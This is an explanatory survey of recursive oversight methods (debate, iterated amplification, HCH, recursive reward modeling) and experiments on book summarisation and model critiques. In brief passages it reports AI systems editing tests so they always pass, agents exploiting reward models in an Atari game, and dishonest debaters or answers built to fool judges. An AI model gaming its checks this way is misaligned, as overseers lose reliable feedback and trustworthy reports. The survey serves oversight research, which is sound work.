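# Recursive oversight: replacing the judgement of whole AI outputs with checks on single steps

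## Judging a whole answer and judging one step of it

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on work that is too long or too hard for a person to judge as a whole. Each method splits the work, or the argument for it, into smaller parts, usually repeatedly, until the parts are small enough for a person to judge. The methods belong to the wider field of scalable oversight, where researchers look for ways to give accurate feedback to AI systems that outperform their supervisors.

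Three proposals for recursive oversight appeared between May and November 2018. Two came from OpenAI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by putting easier ones to copies of the system being trained. The third, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), came mostly from researchers at DeepMind. It proposed recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help a person evaluate another AI system's work. All three proposals assume that people can judge the parts of an output, a weaker assumption than that they can judge the whole.

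### Why training needs a judge

In feedback-based training, an AI system produces an output, the output receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where the score can come from. A program can work out who won a game of Go, but a person has to judge whether a car is driving well, because no program can. They call a third group of tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these tasks or take in enough of what is going on to judge how well a machine is doing them. The machine could eventually be scored on results such as economic growth, but waiting several years for each score would make training very slow.

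Here, "the judge" means whoever supplies the verdicts, either a person or a weaker model standing in for one, with limited time and expertise. Ordinary training from human feedback works with such a judge because judging is often easier than doing. In an example from Irving and colleagues, hardly anyone could work out the joint movements that make a simulated robot do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, but they also list cases where an unaided person cannot evaluate the outcome. The material may be very technical, like machine code, or very complex, like a folded protein. The effects may come late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. An output may also be too long to evaluate unaided, like a hundred-page summary of the evidence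 on quantitative easing, another of Irving and colleagues' examples.

A judge who cannot assess a piece of work can still score it, but the score then measures how good the work looks. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them based on how good their answers look to a layperson. Paying this way rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

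Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make many small decisions, each with several defensible options, and follow unwritten rules. For instance, it should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. The finished paper might look the same whether or not the agent broke this rule, so even an expert who read all of it could miss the fault. Li and colleagues also note that bad supervision in software training has already led AI systems to edit tests so that they always pass. In some cases, the systems went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

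### From a whole code change to one version number

*Global verification* means reading a whole paper or program and judging it correct or incorrect. A *local check* judges one step or subclaim, taking everything else as given. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a dispute can move from global verification to a local check.

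Suppose an AI system writes a large pull request, a proposed set of edits to a program that other programmers review before accepting. Under global verification, an expert would review every pull request the system produces in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have a second AI system act as a hostile reviewer. The coding system claims that the change is correct, and the reviewing system replies that one function returns a wrong value on a particular input. The coding system defends the function by tracing it line by line on that input to the value it says is right. The reviewing system then narrows its attack to a single line of the trace, a call to a library function, and claims that the library does not behave as described. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing system answers that the production environment runs a different version from the one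 documented.

A person can look that up if they know what a library version is and where to find the number. They do not need to understand the change, or even the function.

It is less obvious what the lookup establishes about the whole pull request. If the versions differ, the coding system's defence has lost its support, and the judge has good reason to side with the reviewer. If the versions match, only this objection has failed, and the change could still contain other bugs. The judge can still take the result as evidence for the whole change, but only by trusting that a reviewer trained to win would have raised a better objection if it had one. That inference depends mostly on the choice of path. Irving and colleagues compare it to an amateur watching two Go professionals play a single game. The amateur can conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player, despite being unable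 to evaluate the moves directly.

Checking one step helps a person judge the whole answer only if some structure connects the step to the answer and there is some reason to think this step was the one worth checking. In debate, an opponent provides that reason by disputing the step. Iterated amplification has no opponent, and the person relies on the answers to all the subquestions they asked.

### Trees of claims

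A *decomposition* connects a whole answer to its steps by splitting a question or claim into parts whose answers settle it. Parts phrased as questions are *subquestions*, and parts phrased as statements are *subclaims*. Each part can be split again, which produces a tree with the original question or claim at the root. The subclaims at the bottom, which go to the judge without further splitting, are *atomic claims*, such as "Production runs this version of the library."

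Combining the answers to the parts into an answer to the whole requires a rule, called the *aggregator*. The simplest is "all must be true", under which a single false subclaim is enough to reject the conclusion. Li and colleagues describe a less strict rule for their social-science agent, in which a modelling assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. If that majority is large enough, the assumption still counts as justified when a few of the papers turn out to be wrong.

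The size of the tree depends on its *width*, q, which is the number of parts at each split, and its *depth*, d, which is the number of successive splits. A full tree has q^d atomic claims, so a tree with a width of ten and a depth of four has 10,000. The approach is attractive mainly because a dispute can follow one branch down from the root, passing only four splits and ending at one atomic claim.

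Even work that looks like one long chain can be arranged as a tree. Suppose the claim is that a computation of about a million steps was carried out correctly. Its defender states the result at the halfway point, which splits the claim into two subclaims that must both be true: that the first half leads from the start to the stated midpoint, and that the second half leads from there to the end. Repeated halving reaches single steps after about 20 rounds of splitting, since 2^20 is a little over a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this as the natural decomposition of any step-by-step check, with width 2 and a depth equal to the logarithm of the number of steps. A judge who follows one line of dispute down the tree checks one step instead of a million.

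### What the parts have to satisfy

For local checks to do the work of global verification, four things need to be true:

- The judge can understand a part alone, without the rest of the argument.
- The parts, if they are all right, together establish the whole.
- When a part is wrong, someone can find it at a bearable cost.
- The judge is right about the parts that reach them.

A scheme can meet any three of these requirements and still fail. Barnes and colleagues illustrate their debate rules with a dispute about counting prime numbers, and a variation on it shows each failure separately. Suppose an AI system claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this claim with two subclaims, that there are three primes up to 5 and that there are two primes between 5 and 10.

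The only problem with this version is the word "between". The second subclaim is true (5 and 7) if the range includes 5 and false if it doesn't. A judge who sees only that subclaim cannot tell which reading the argument depends on. Once someone specifies the range as 6 to 10, the two counts cover every number exactly once, and anybody can easily check which count is false.

Suppose the system fixes the range the other way and writes "from 5 to 10, counting both ends". Both subclaims are now clear and true, but the total is still wrong because 5 is counted twice. A judge who checks the parts but not whether they add up will pass everything. Barnes and Christiano describe this happening in debates between people in *Debate update*, a later report from the same line of research. A dishonest debater made claims that were each correct but misleading together, and the honest debater, who had to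 pick one claim to dispute, had no false claim to pick. Parts can also fail to establish the whole because one is missing. Leike and colleagues warn that if the person evaluating a task forgets one aspect of it, training may push that aspect in any direction.

Checking single steps can fail when finding the false step takes too much computation. Suppose a system claims that the product of two enormous primes has no divisors except 1 and itself. It splits the candidate divisors into ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Every subclaim is clear, and together they would prove the original claim. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both sides know that the argument contains a false subclaim. A judge could confirm a divisor with one division if somebody named it, but finding the false subclaim would mean factoring the number, and no fast method for that is known.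 Barnes and Christiano give a similar example as a simplified illustration. They take the underlying difficulty seriously because they encountered it in ordinary-language arguments about physics.

The remaining failure is that the judge can get a single step wrong, even when the split is clean and the opponent has shown the judge the false part. If that part reads "91 is prime", the judge may think it seems right and accept it, although 91 is 7 times 13. A careful judge can redo the arithmetic, but in messier subjects the difference between the right and the wrong answer may be too small to settle by checking again. When Barnes and Christiano laid out parts of honest arguments for physics questions, the largest disagreement left at the lowest level was over whether a claim was about 100 per cent or 96 per cent certain. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with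 the honest argument, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

The requirements also conflict. Smaller parts are easier to judge, but they include less context, and there are more of them to search for a mistake. Barnes and colleagues expected the loss of context to be a general problem because any successful scheme will probably have to break off small pieces of an argument, which makes their wording ambiguous.

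### Some terms from complexity theory

Much of the theory of recursive oversight draws on computational complexity, the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is one million, while the exponential 2^n has 31 digits. Theorists roughly equate polynomial time with "feasible", and Irving and colleagues model the limited judge as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm.

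*NP* is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take exponential time with known methods in the worst case, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it and ticking off the points. Training with global verification is similar, since the AI system searches for an answer and the judge checks it. If everything people wanted from AI systems were this easy to check, they would have little need for recursive oversight.

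*PSPACE* contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, most theorists believe, much more. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is a PSPACE problem. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that an opening move wins, because whether it wins depends on the whole tree of possible replies and replies to those replies. Irving and colleagues use PSPACE to describe which problems debate could in principle settle if the debaters had unlimited computing power, and they stress that the comparison is an analogy.

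An *oracle* is a black box that answers a question in a single step, without showing how it reached the answer. In the more recent theory, the oracle is human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a plan written in ordinary language as an algorithm with some steps that require asking a person a yes-or-no question, and they look for protocols that need few such questions. A protocol here consists of the rules of the exchange and the method for turning the judge's answers into rewards.

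Theorists want a protocol to be complete and sound. *Completeness* means that an honest party with a correct answer can win, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that a false answer loses or gets caught, whatever its defender does, though some theorems guarantee this only on average or only with some probability. Either property is of little use alone, because a judge can achieve perfect completeness by accepting every answer or perfect soundness by rejecting every answer.

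Both guarantees leave out one of the four requirements, that people judge atomic claims correctly. In the definitions that Li and colleagues use, the correct answer to an atomic claim is whatever the oracle returns. A proof of completeness and soundness can therefore show that a protocol preserves human judgement from the atomic claims up to the root, but experiments are needed to test whether that judgement is correct.

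## Iterated amplification: answering through subquestions

In iterated amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model in training answer them, and the person combines the answers.

### One round of the cycle

Christiano and colleagues call the person H, the model X, and the two working together "Amplify^H(X)", or in plainer words the amplified system. One round has four steps:

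1. The person receives a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers it. The person reads the answer and writes the next subquestion, and this repeats a fixed number of times.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X to give that same answer when it receives the original question alone.

The first three steps are the amplification, and the last is often called distillation. The amplified system is slow because it needs a person and several calls to the model. If training works, the new X is nearly as good and much faster. In the next round, the person has better assistants and can answer harder questions, so X learns from those answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents this as a series of separate systems, in which X_k answers the subquestions that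 help to train X_(k+1). Christiano and colleagues instead updated a single model continually, so their rounds were not sharply separated.

At the start, X answers at random, so it can't help the person. The person can still answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. The person can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle.

A person would be far too slow to do this for every training question. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, H', to imitate how the person chooses each subquestion and the final answer. H' then produced most of the training data in the person's place. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions directly. But it needs constant updating, because the answers it reads come from X, which keeps changing.

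Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a search procedure consults the network many times to find better ones, and training adjusts the network to predict what the search will choose. The rules of Go determine who won, but amplification has no such score. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the answers to the subquestions. Someone comparing two designs for a transit system might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, but must still decide how much risk is worth how much money. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgements along with the facts.

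### Two rounds with eight lockers

The easiest of the 2018 tasks to work through by hand involves moving along a chain. Suppose each of eight lockers contains a slip with the number of another locker. Locker 1 points to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 5 and 5 back to 1, while 3 and 6 point to each other. The task is to find which locker you reach from a given starting locker after a given number of steps. The person has time to open three lockers. The model can read all eight slips at once, but at first it can't use them to answer the question.

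In the first round, a typical question is "Where do two steps from locker 1 lead?" The person opens locker 1, finds a 4, opens locker 4, finds a 7, and answers 7. They don't need the model. Training on many questions like this, with the slips arranged differently each time, teaches X to answer two-step and three-step questions directly.

In the second round, the person has to say where four steps from locker 1 lead, which would require checking more lockers than they have time for. They ask X where two steps from locker 1 lead, and X answers 7. They then ask where two steps from locker 7 lead, and X answers 8. The person answers 8, and X learns to give that answer to the four-step question. X may not go through locker 7 to reach it, because distillation trains X on the question and the final answer but not on the steps between them.

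The person opened no lockers in the second round and contributed only the knowledge that two steps plus two steps make four. With one extra locker for odd numbers, the same rule lets X handle seven steps after the second round, then 15, 31 and 63. At 63 steps, the person still does no more work than before, but could not realistically check the answer by following the chain themselves.

### The tree that the model imitates

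If distillation were perfect, then after the first round X would answer as the person would alone. After the second, it would answer as the person would with help from copies of themselves. After the third, those copies would have helpers too. With each round, X would answer as a deeper tree of people would, although nobody ever assembles that tree.

The unlimited version of this tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question after asking copies of themselves subquestions, and those copies can ask further copies, and so on without end. Barnes gave the example of choosing where to go on holiday on the podcast AXRP in 2021. One copy of you looks up the price of flights, another climates, and another travel restrictions.

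Ought, a non-profit that studied this kind of delegation, illustrates its scale on the project page *Factored Cognition*. In its example, you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer reaches you at once. If every copy can call on 100 more, there are a million copies on the third level below you. HCH has no last level, so nobody could run it. Iterated amplification avoids this problem by splitting a question only once per round and having the model answer the subquestions in place of the lower levels.

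HCH is a useful definition of the training's target. If the scheme works perfectly, X gives the answers HCH would give, which may not be true. Barnes describes the case for trusting HCH as a claim that everyone in the tree is trying to give a good answer, so its answers should serve the person who asked. I would add that good intentions throughout the tree do not rule out a bad result, for example if everyone shares the same blind spot.

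The other doubt is whether HCH is able to answer hard questions. Ought's example of a question too big for 15 minutes is what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry, a conjectured symmetry of particle physics, is spontaneously broken. Nobody in the tree has more than 15 minutes, so nobody learns the physics. If HCH can answer at all, the understanding has to be spread over many people who each hold a fragment. Cotra spells out the assumption this relies on: above some threshold of general ability, a person can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given unlimited time and memory and assistants as capable as themselves, and at least some human experts are above that threshold. Whether this holds is an empirical question, and Ought ran experiments on splitting open-ended work partly to test it.

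### What the person has to be able to do

The scheme requires only that the person be able to take one useful step on every question in the tree. They can either answer the question outright or choose subquestions and combine the answers into something better than X would have produced alone. They never have to judge whether a finished answer is right.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, breaks this into two assumptions, that a person can identify clear smaller components of any piece of the task, and that a person can do the very smallest pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. For defending a computer network, the suggested components are attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. A person could easily forget the interaction and miss any attack that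 needs both the servers and the routers, and nobody else in the scheme reviews the split.

"Every question" is also a demanding requirement, because it includes the subquestions that copies would ask, many of which the designers would never have thought interesting in themselves. X has to practise on these too, and Christiano and colleagues leave it to the designer to assemble a set of training questions that includes them.

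A step only has to help a little for training to continue. If ten copies of X working together do 10 per cent better than one copy, X still has something better to imitate. The copies can work wastefully and one after another, which would be hopelessly slow for a human team, and they have no careers or office politics to distract them. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals even with these handicaps, and take this as support for their key assumption. But organisations also have an advantage that the comparison leaves out. Their employees get to know a project over months and can ask their manager what a request meant, while each copy of X answers its own subquestion independently of the others.

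A small improvement at each step does not guarantee a correct final answer. If splitting questions helps for a while and then stops helping, training settles where X and the amplified system give the same answers, some of which may be wrong. Guaranteeing correctness requires a stronger condition: the person's combined answer must be right whenever the answers to the subquestions are right.

### Why the answers should be correct, and where the argument breaks

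Under the stronger condition, correctness follows by induction: it holds for the simplest questions, and each round extends it to slightly harder ones. Say that a question has depth 0 if the person can answer it unaided, and otherwise that its depth is the number of successive splits needed to reach such questions. The argument has three premises:

- The person answers every question of depth 0 correctly.
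- For any deeper question, the person can find subquestions of lower depth, and turns correct answers to them into a correct answer to the whole.
- After each round, X gives the same answers as the amplified system it learned from, including on every subquestion that later rounds will ask.

After the first round, X is right about everything at depth 0. If X is right up to some depth, the person can use it to answer questions one level deeper, and distillation trains the next X to give those answers. Repeating this eventually produces a correct answer to every question of finite depth.

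The copying premise does not hold in real training, because X imitates the amplified system imperfectly. When Christiano and colleagues tracked accuracy on the chain-following task, X was always less accurate than the amplified system. At each depth, the amplified system was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own.

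In the locker example, suppose X has wrongly learned that two steps from locker 7 lead to locker 5. A person working on the four-step question asks X where the first two steps lead and gets 7, then asks where two steps from 7 lead and gets 5. They reason correctly from these replies and answer 5, which X then learns to give as the answer to the four-step question. The person could have caught this mistake by opening two lockers. But a 32-step answer depends on two 16-step answers that they have no time to check, and errors can accumulate from one round to the next.

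Christiano and colleagues partly protected against this. The amplified system used an average over recent versions of X, which seemed to make training more stable in early experiments. The procedure for splitting questions could also return a question mark when X's answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. That helps with contradictions, but the wrong answer about locker 7 doesn't contradict anything the person has seen.

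A copy can also match the amplified system on the training questions but behave differently elsewhere. Cotra therefore requires distillation to preserve alignment, meaning that the new model acts as its overseer would have and picks up no conflicting aims. Alignment also has to persist as ability increases. If an early model is harmless only because it is too weak to do damage, that is no reason to trust a stronger successor. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version in which the amplified system also oversees the model itself at intervals during training. This addresses the risk of different behaviour outside the training questions, but the person and their assistants must then assess a model as well as split questions and combine answers.

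Using the amplified system to score answers would change the argument too. Christiano and colleagues trained X to reproduce answers, but suspected that in many important applications, developers would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximise it. X would then search for whatever scores well, including any answer that fools the person and their assistants. The person would again be judging finished work, though with help.

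### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five algorithmic tasks. They used a hand-written program instead of a person to split the questions, and they counted how often training used the program.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do k steps along a chain lead? | Take half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
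| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Look up the definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the connected group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many links separate two points in a network? | Find the first stop on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
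| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first open place with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 during training, so the largest version of the locker task had 64 lockers. The size went up whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of the amplified system's answers. This rule did not require the correct answers.

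The researchers also trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only the thousands of splits in the table. X trained for slightly more steps than the supervised model, but much less of its training material had to come from an expert, which is what matters when the expert is a person.

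The shortest-path task shows that a split can be useful without making the question smaller. To find the first stop on a route, the program asks X for a suggestion, then gets a second one by either asking X again or picking a neighbouring point at random. It discards any suggestion that is not next to the starting point. If both remain, it asks X about distances and keeps the closer one. This only makes a good answer somewhat more likely, but X still learned the task.

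These results are mainly evidence about copying. They show that, on these tasks, a model that starts out answering at random can improve by learning from a system built on its own answers, which was not guaranteed. The other two premises held by design. Christiano and colleagues picked problems with known algorithms, wrote the splits themselves, and made sure the program's most basic questions were automatically answered correctly. They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often. They acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy splits that such tasks would need.

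OpenAI said in its 2018 announcement that it planned to use real people later. A limited literature search found no subsequent experiment that ran the full cycle with people doing the splitting. *SAGE-32B* (2026) uses a similar name, "Distillation and Amplification", for a pipeline in which a smaller model learns from five million examples generated with a larger one, without people doing any splitting.

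An undated forum post, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, attributes the pessimism about the method to Ought's attempts to divide work into pieces that people could finish quickly, which the post's author thinks failed. The author doubts that this settles the matter, because amplification does not require quick pieces. That is correct as far as the inductive argument goes. A person could spend a week on each split, provided that H' could learn to imitate what they did.

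## Recursive reward modeling: helpers for the evaluator

In recursive reward modeling, one AI system produces a whole piece of work and other AI systems help a person evaluate it. The person splits up only the work of judging the result, whereas amplification requires them to split up the work of answering a question.

### From ratings to helpers

Recursive reward modeling builds on ordinary reward modeling, in which a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict a user's feedback, such as which of two attempts they prefer. The reward model can then score far more of an AI agent's attempts than a person could look at. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve, which the user teaches, from how to achieve it, which the agent finds by trial and error.

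For tasks where the user can't tell a good outcome from a bad one, Leike and colleagues propose a chain of agents:

1. The user trains an agent, A_1, on a task they can evaluate alone.
2. A_1 helps the user evaluate the work of a new agent, A_2, which trains on the resulting feedback.
3. A_2 helps the user evaluate A_3, and so on.

A helper might look up background information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret the new agent's internal workings or solve a smaller problem the user gives it. Leike and colleagues think it may make more sense in practice to train all the agents together, possibly as copies of one model, so that the helpers practise on the right kind of material.

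The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To score its drafts directly, the user would have to read each one in full. Helpers could instead summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The user would then score the novel using these reports. For an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers, a helper would review whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper is clear, interesting, novel and faithful to the results.

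Leike and colleagues use logic to describe what each extra helper adds. A user without helpers can evaluate claims of the form "there is an x that works", because the agent supplies x and the user checks it. One helper extends this to claims of the form "there is an x that works for every y". For example, the claim might be that some network design withstands every attack. The agent A_2 proposes a design, the helper A_1 looks for an attack that breaks it, and the user only judges whether that attack breaks that design. Each further helper adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". The analogy assumes that the helper finds a successful attack whenever one exists.

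### What the helpers' tasks have to be like

The chain works only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. Summarising a novel's plot meets this condition because it concerns one aspect of the novel and takes much less writing than the novel itself. Leike and colleagues think most educated people could do the helpers' work in this example, although few could write the novel.

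Other tasks may not break up this way. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, point out that evaluating a plan for solving climate change may raise complex economic questions. Answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change, so the helper's task could be as hard as the original one. Yes-or-no questions are a simpler exception, because producing a "yes" takes no effort but checking it can take as much work as answering the question from scratch. Leike and colleagues would ask for an explanation with the answer, because an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

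The user also has to be able to assess the helpers' reports, since the user's feedback on those reports trains the helpers. Suppose a helper reports that nothing earlier in the book prepares the reader for a character's change of heart in chapter 30. The user can read chapter 30, but the preparation might be in chapter 4. To check the report, the user needs either a second helper to search the earlier chapters or the time to read them.

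Finally, the reports together have to cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to split up the evaluation while another names any aspects the proposal omits. This gives the user a more specific question to judge, but it relies on the second agent to notice what is missing.

Leike and colleagues call the scheme an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation. The user and their helpers still form an amplified system, but it produces a score instead of an answer. An agent trained on these scores could write a novel that no group of people could assemble from parts, as long as the user and helpers can recognise that it is good. But the agent can also learn to exploit faults in the scoring.

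Leike and colleagues illustrated this with an Atari game. Researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. A user who keeps giving feedback during training can correct loopholes like this if they notice them. In a chain of agents, the user would notice many loopholes only through helpers that have faults of their own. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would grow from one agent to the next. They suggested using several helpers at once, or training some to look for the others' errors.

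### Summarising whole books

Summarising a novel's plot was one of the helpers' tasks in the 2018 proposal. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a model to do this without anyone reading the books during training. The books were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words. The labelers, who were paid to write and judge summaries, needed more than 12 hours to read a book and over an hour to summarise it. That is more than 50 times as long as they spent on a single task when the work was split up.

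A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated the process on the results until there was one summary of the whole book. This usually took three rounds after the passages were summarised. For context, the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as would fit.

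Labelers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and their choices trained a reward model. In these comparisons, they judged whether a summary covered the important information, was accurate and made sense by itself. At higher levels, they also considered whether it described larger themes or just listed events. Each summary received its own reward, and the quality of the final summary did not affect the rewards for lower-level summaries.

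Labelers compared each summary only with the text the model had received. When the model summarized a passage, that text came from the book, but at every higher level it was a set of summaries the model had written. Labelers treated those summaries as the truth, so they could approve an accurate summary of inaccurate summaries. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to use the lower summaries as an aid and let labelers consult the book when something was confusing or contradictory. But their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and this approach would also have complicated the software and the labelers' work.

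"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" describes its method as both amplification and recursive reward modeling. It is amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, and it is recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help people judge the higher ones. In practice, the lower summaries replaced the book instead of helping people evaluate a summary of it, so the study is a weaker test of the 2018 proposal.

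To test the finished model, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in its training data. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and then rated each other's summaries and the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 per cent received a 5, scores that people's summaries sometimes received too. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than people's. They also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any individual step, because mistakes from every level affected the final result.

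Some of these mistakes would have been hard for a labeler to catch by comparing a summary only with the passage it covers. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal.

A model's summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant* misidentifies the character who dies. In the novel, the narrator, Finn, dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In the summary, her friend Mo dies instead, yet later appears at a wedding and notices her mother standing alone. Labelers who had read the book gave the summary 2 out of 7. Someone who had seen only the lower-level summaries it was based on might have noticed the contradiction, but could not have corrected it if those summaries already contained the wrong name.

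Omissions can be harder still to detect, because each one may be reasonable. If a book builds up resentment between two characters through small details, each chapter summary may reasonably omit those details, but the final summary then lacks a main theme. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

A small side experiment suggests that the lower levels lose less of the needed information when the model is told what the summary is for. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and included the question at every step of the process. They judged that the final text correctly answered 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But this meant running the whole process again for each question.

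Training on the upper levels did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that combined them did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. The last large model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no firm explanation, but found that labelers agreed with each other less when they worked from less coherent summaries. Errors in the lower-level summaries may therefore have worsened people's judgements as well as the higher-level summaries.

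The study shows that local judgements can train a model to write plausible summaries of very long books at a small fraction of the usual cost. Those judgements were not enough to measure how good the summaries were, so Wu and colleagues paid people to read all 40 test books.

### Critiques of a finished answer

Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested whether a model could help people find flaws in summaries. They chose a much shorter task, summarising what a text says about one topic. One question was about the setting of a story narrated by a follower of "King Steve". The model answered that it was a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. Finding this flaw takes some attention, but anyone can confirm it by looking at the end of the story, where the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve".

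They trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, using examples from people. In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws as they could in three kinds of summary: some by the model, some by people doing their best, and some by people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Labelers in the assisted group also saw eight critiques written by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

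Assisted labelers found about 50 per cent more flaws than unassisted labelers. They found at least one flaw in 78 per cent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 per cent for the unassisted group, and rated these summaries lower on average, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but assisted labelers also found more serious ones.

A longer list could also mean that labelers were accepting bad critiques. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the people who had planted the flaws to check the lists. These checkers judged 71 per cent of the critiques valid in the assisted group and 73 per cent in the unassisted group, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest. Labelers found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without.

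This is good evidence that critiques help, but labelers who saw critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The texts were short enough that one person could evaluate a summary in about ten minutes or less. Help could be more valuable on harder tasks, where people have more to miss, but Saunders and colleagues warn that their positive results might not hold there. A misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a fair critique of a bad one, and people would be less able to tell them apart on harder tasks.

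The researchers also tested whether the model could detect flaws that it failed to point out. They had it write two answers and compared two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. The other used its written critiques, with people judging whether the flaws were real and how serious they were. For summaries, using the model's estimates led to better choices, and the advantage did not shrink in larger models.

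The simplest interpretation is that the model could detect problems it did not state. Saunders and colleagues suggest it may instead have recognised particular labelers' writing styles and learned that some of them wrote weaker summaries. The result also varied by task, with critiques doing better than the estimates on addition and reading-comprehension questions but worse on a logic puzzle.

Saunders and colleagues named training a better summariser on the assisted judgements as a next step towards recursive reward modeling, but they did not do this. They trained their critic only to imitate people and did not use reinforcement learning to reward it for critiques that people accepted. The experiment therefore does not show how useful critiques would remain if training also rewarded persuasive ones.

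### Agents that choose their own subtasks

In the book study, a program decided how to split the task. More recent agents choose what to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (RAO), Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model to hand subtasks to new copies of itself, which could delegate further. Like amplification, RAO splits up the work of producing an answer, but no person chooses the splits or judges the parts. It raises the same problem as recursive reward modeling, because every copy needs a reward for work that may have no known correct answer.

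Each copy receives a score between 0 and 1 for its own subtask. It can also receive a bonus of a constant λ times the average score of the copies it delegated to. With λ = 0.4, a copy that scores 1 and delegated to copies that average 0.5 receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Gandhi and colleagues used this bonus only where the untrained model delegated too little.

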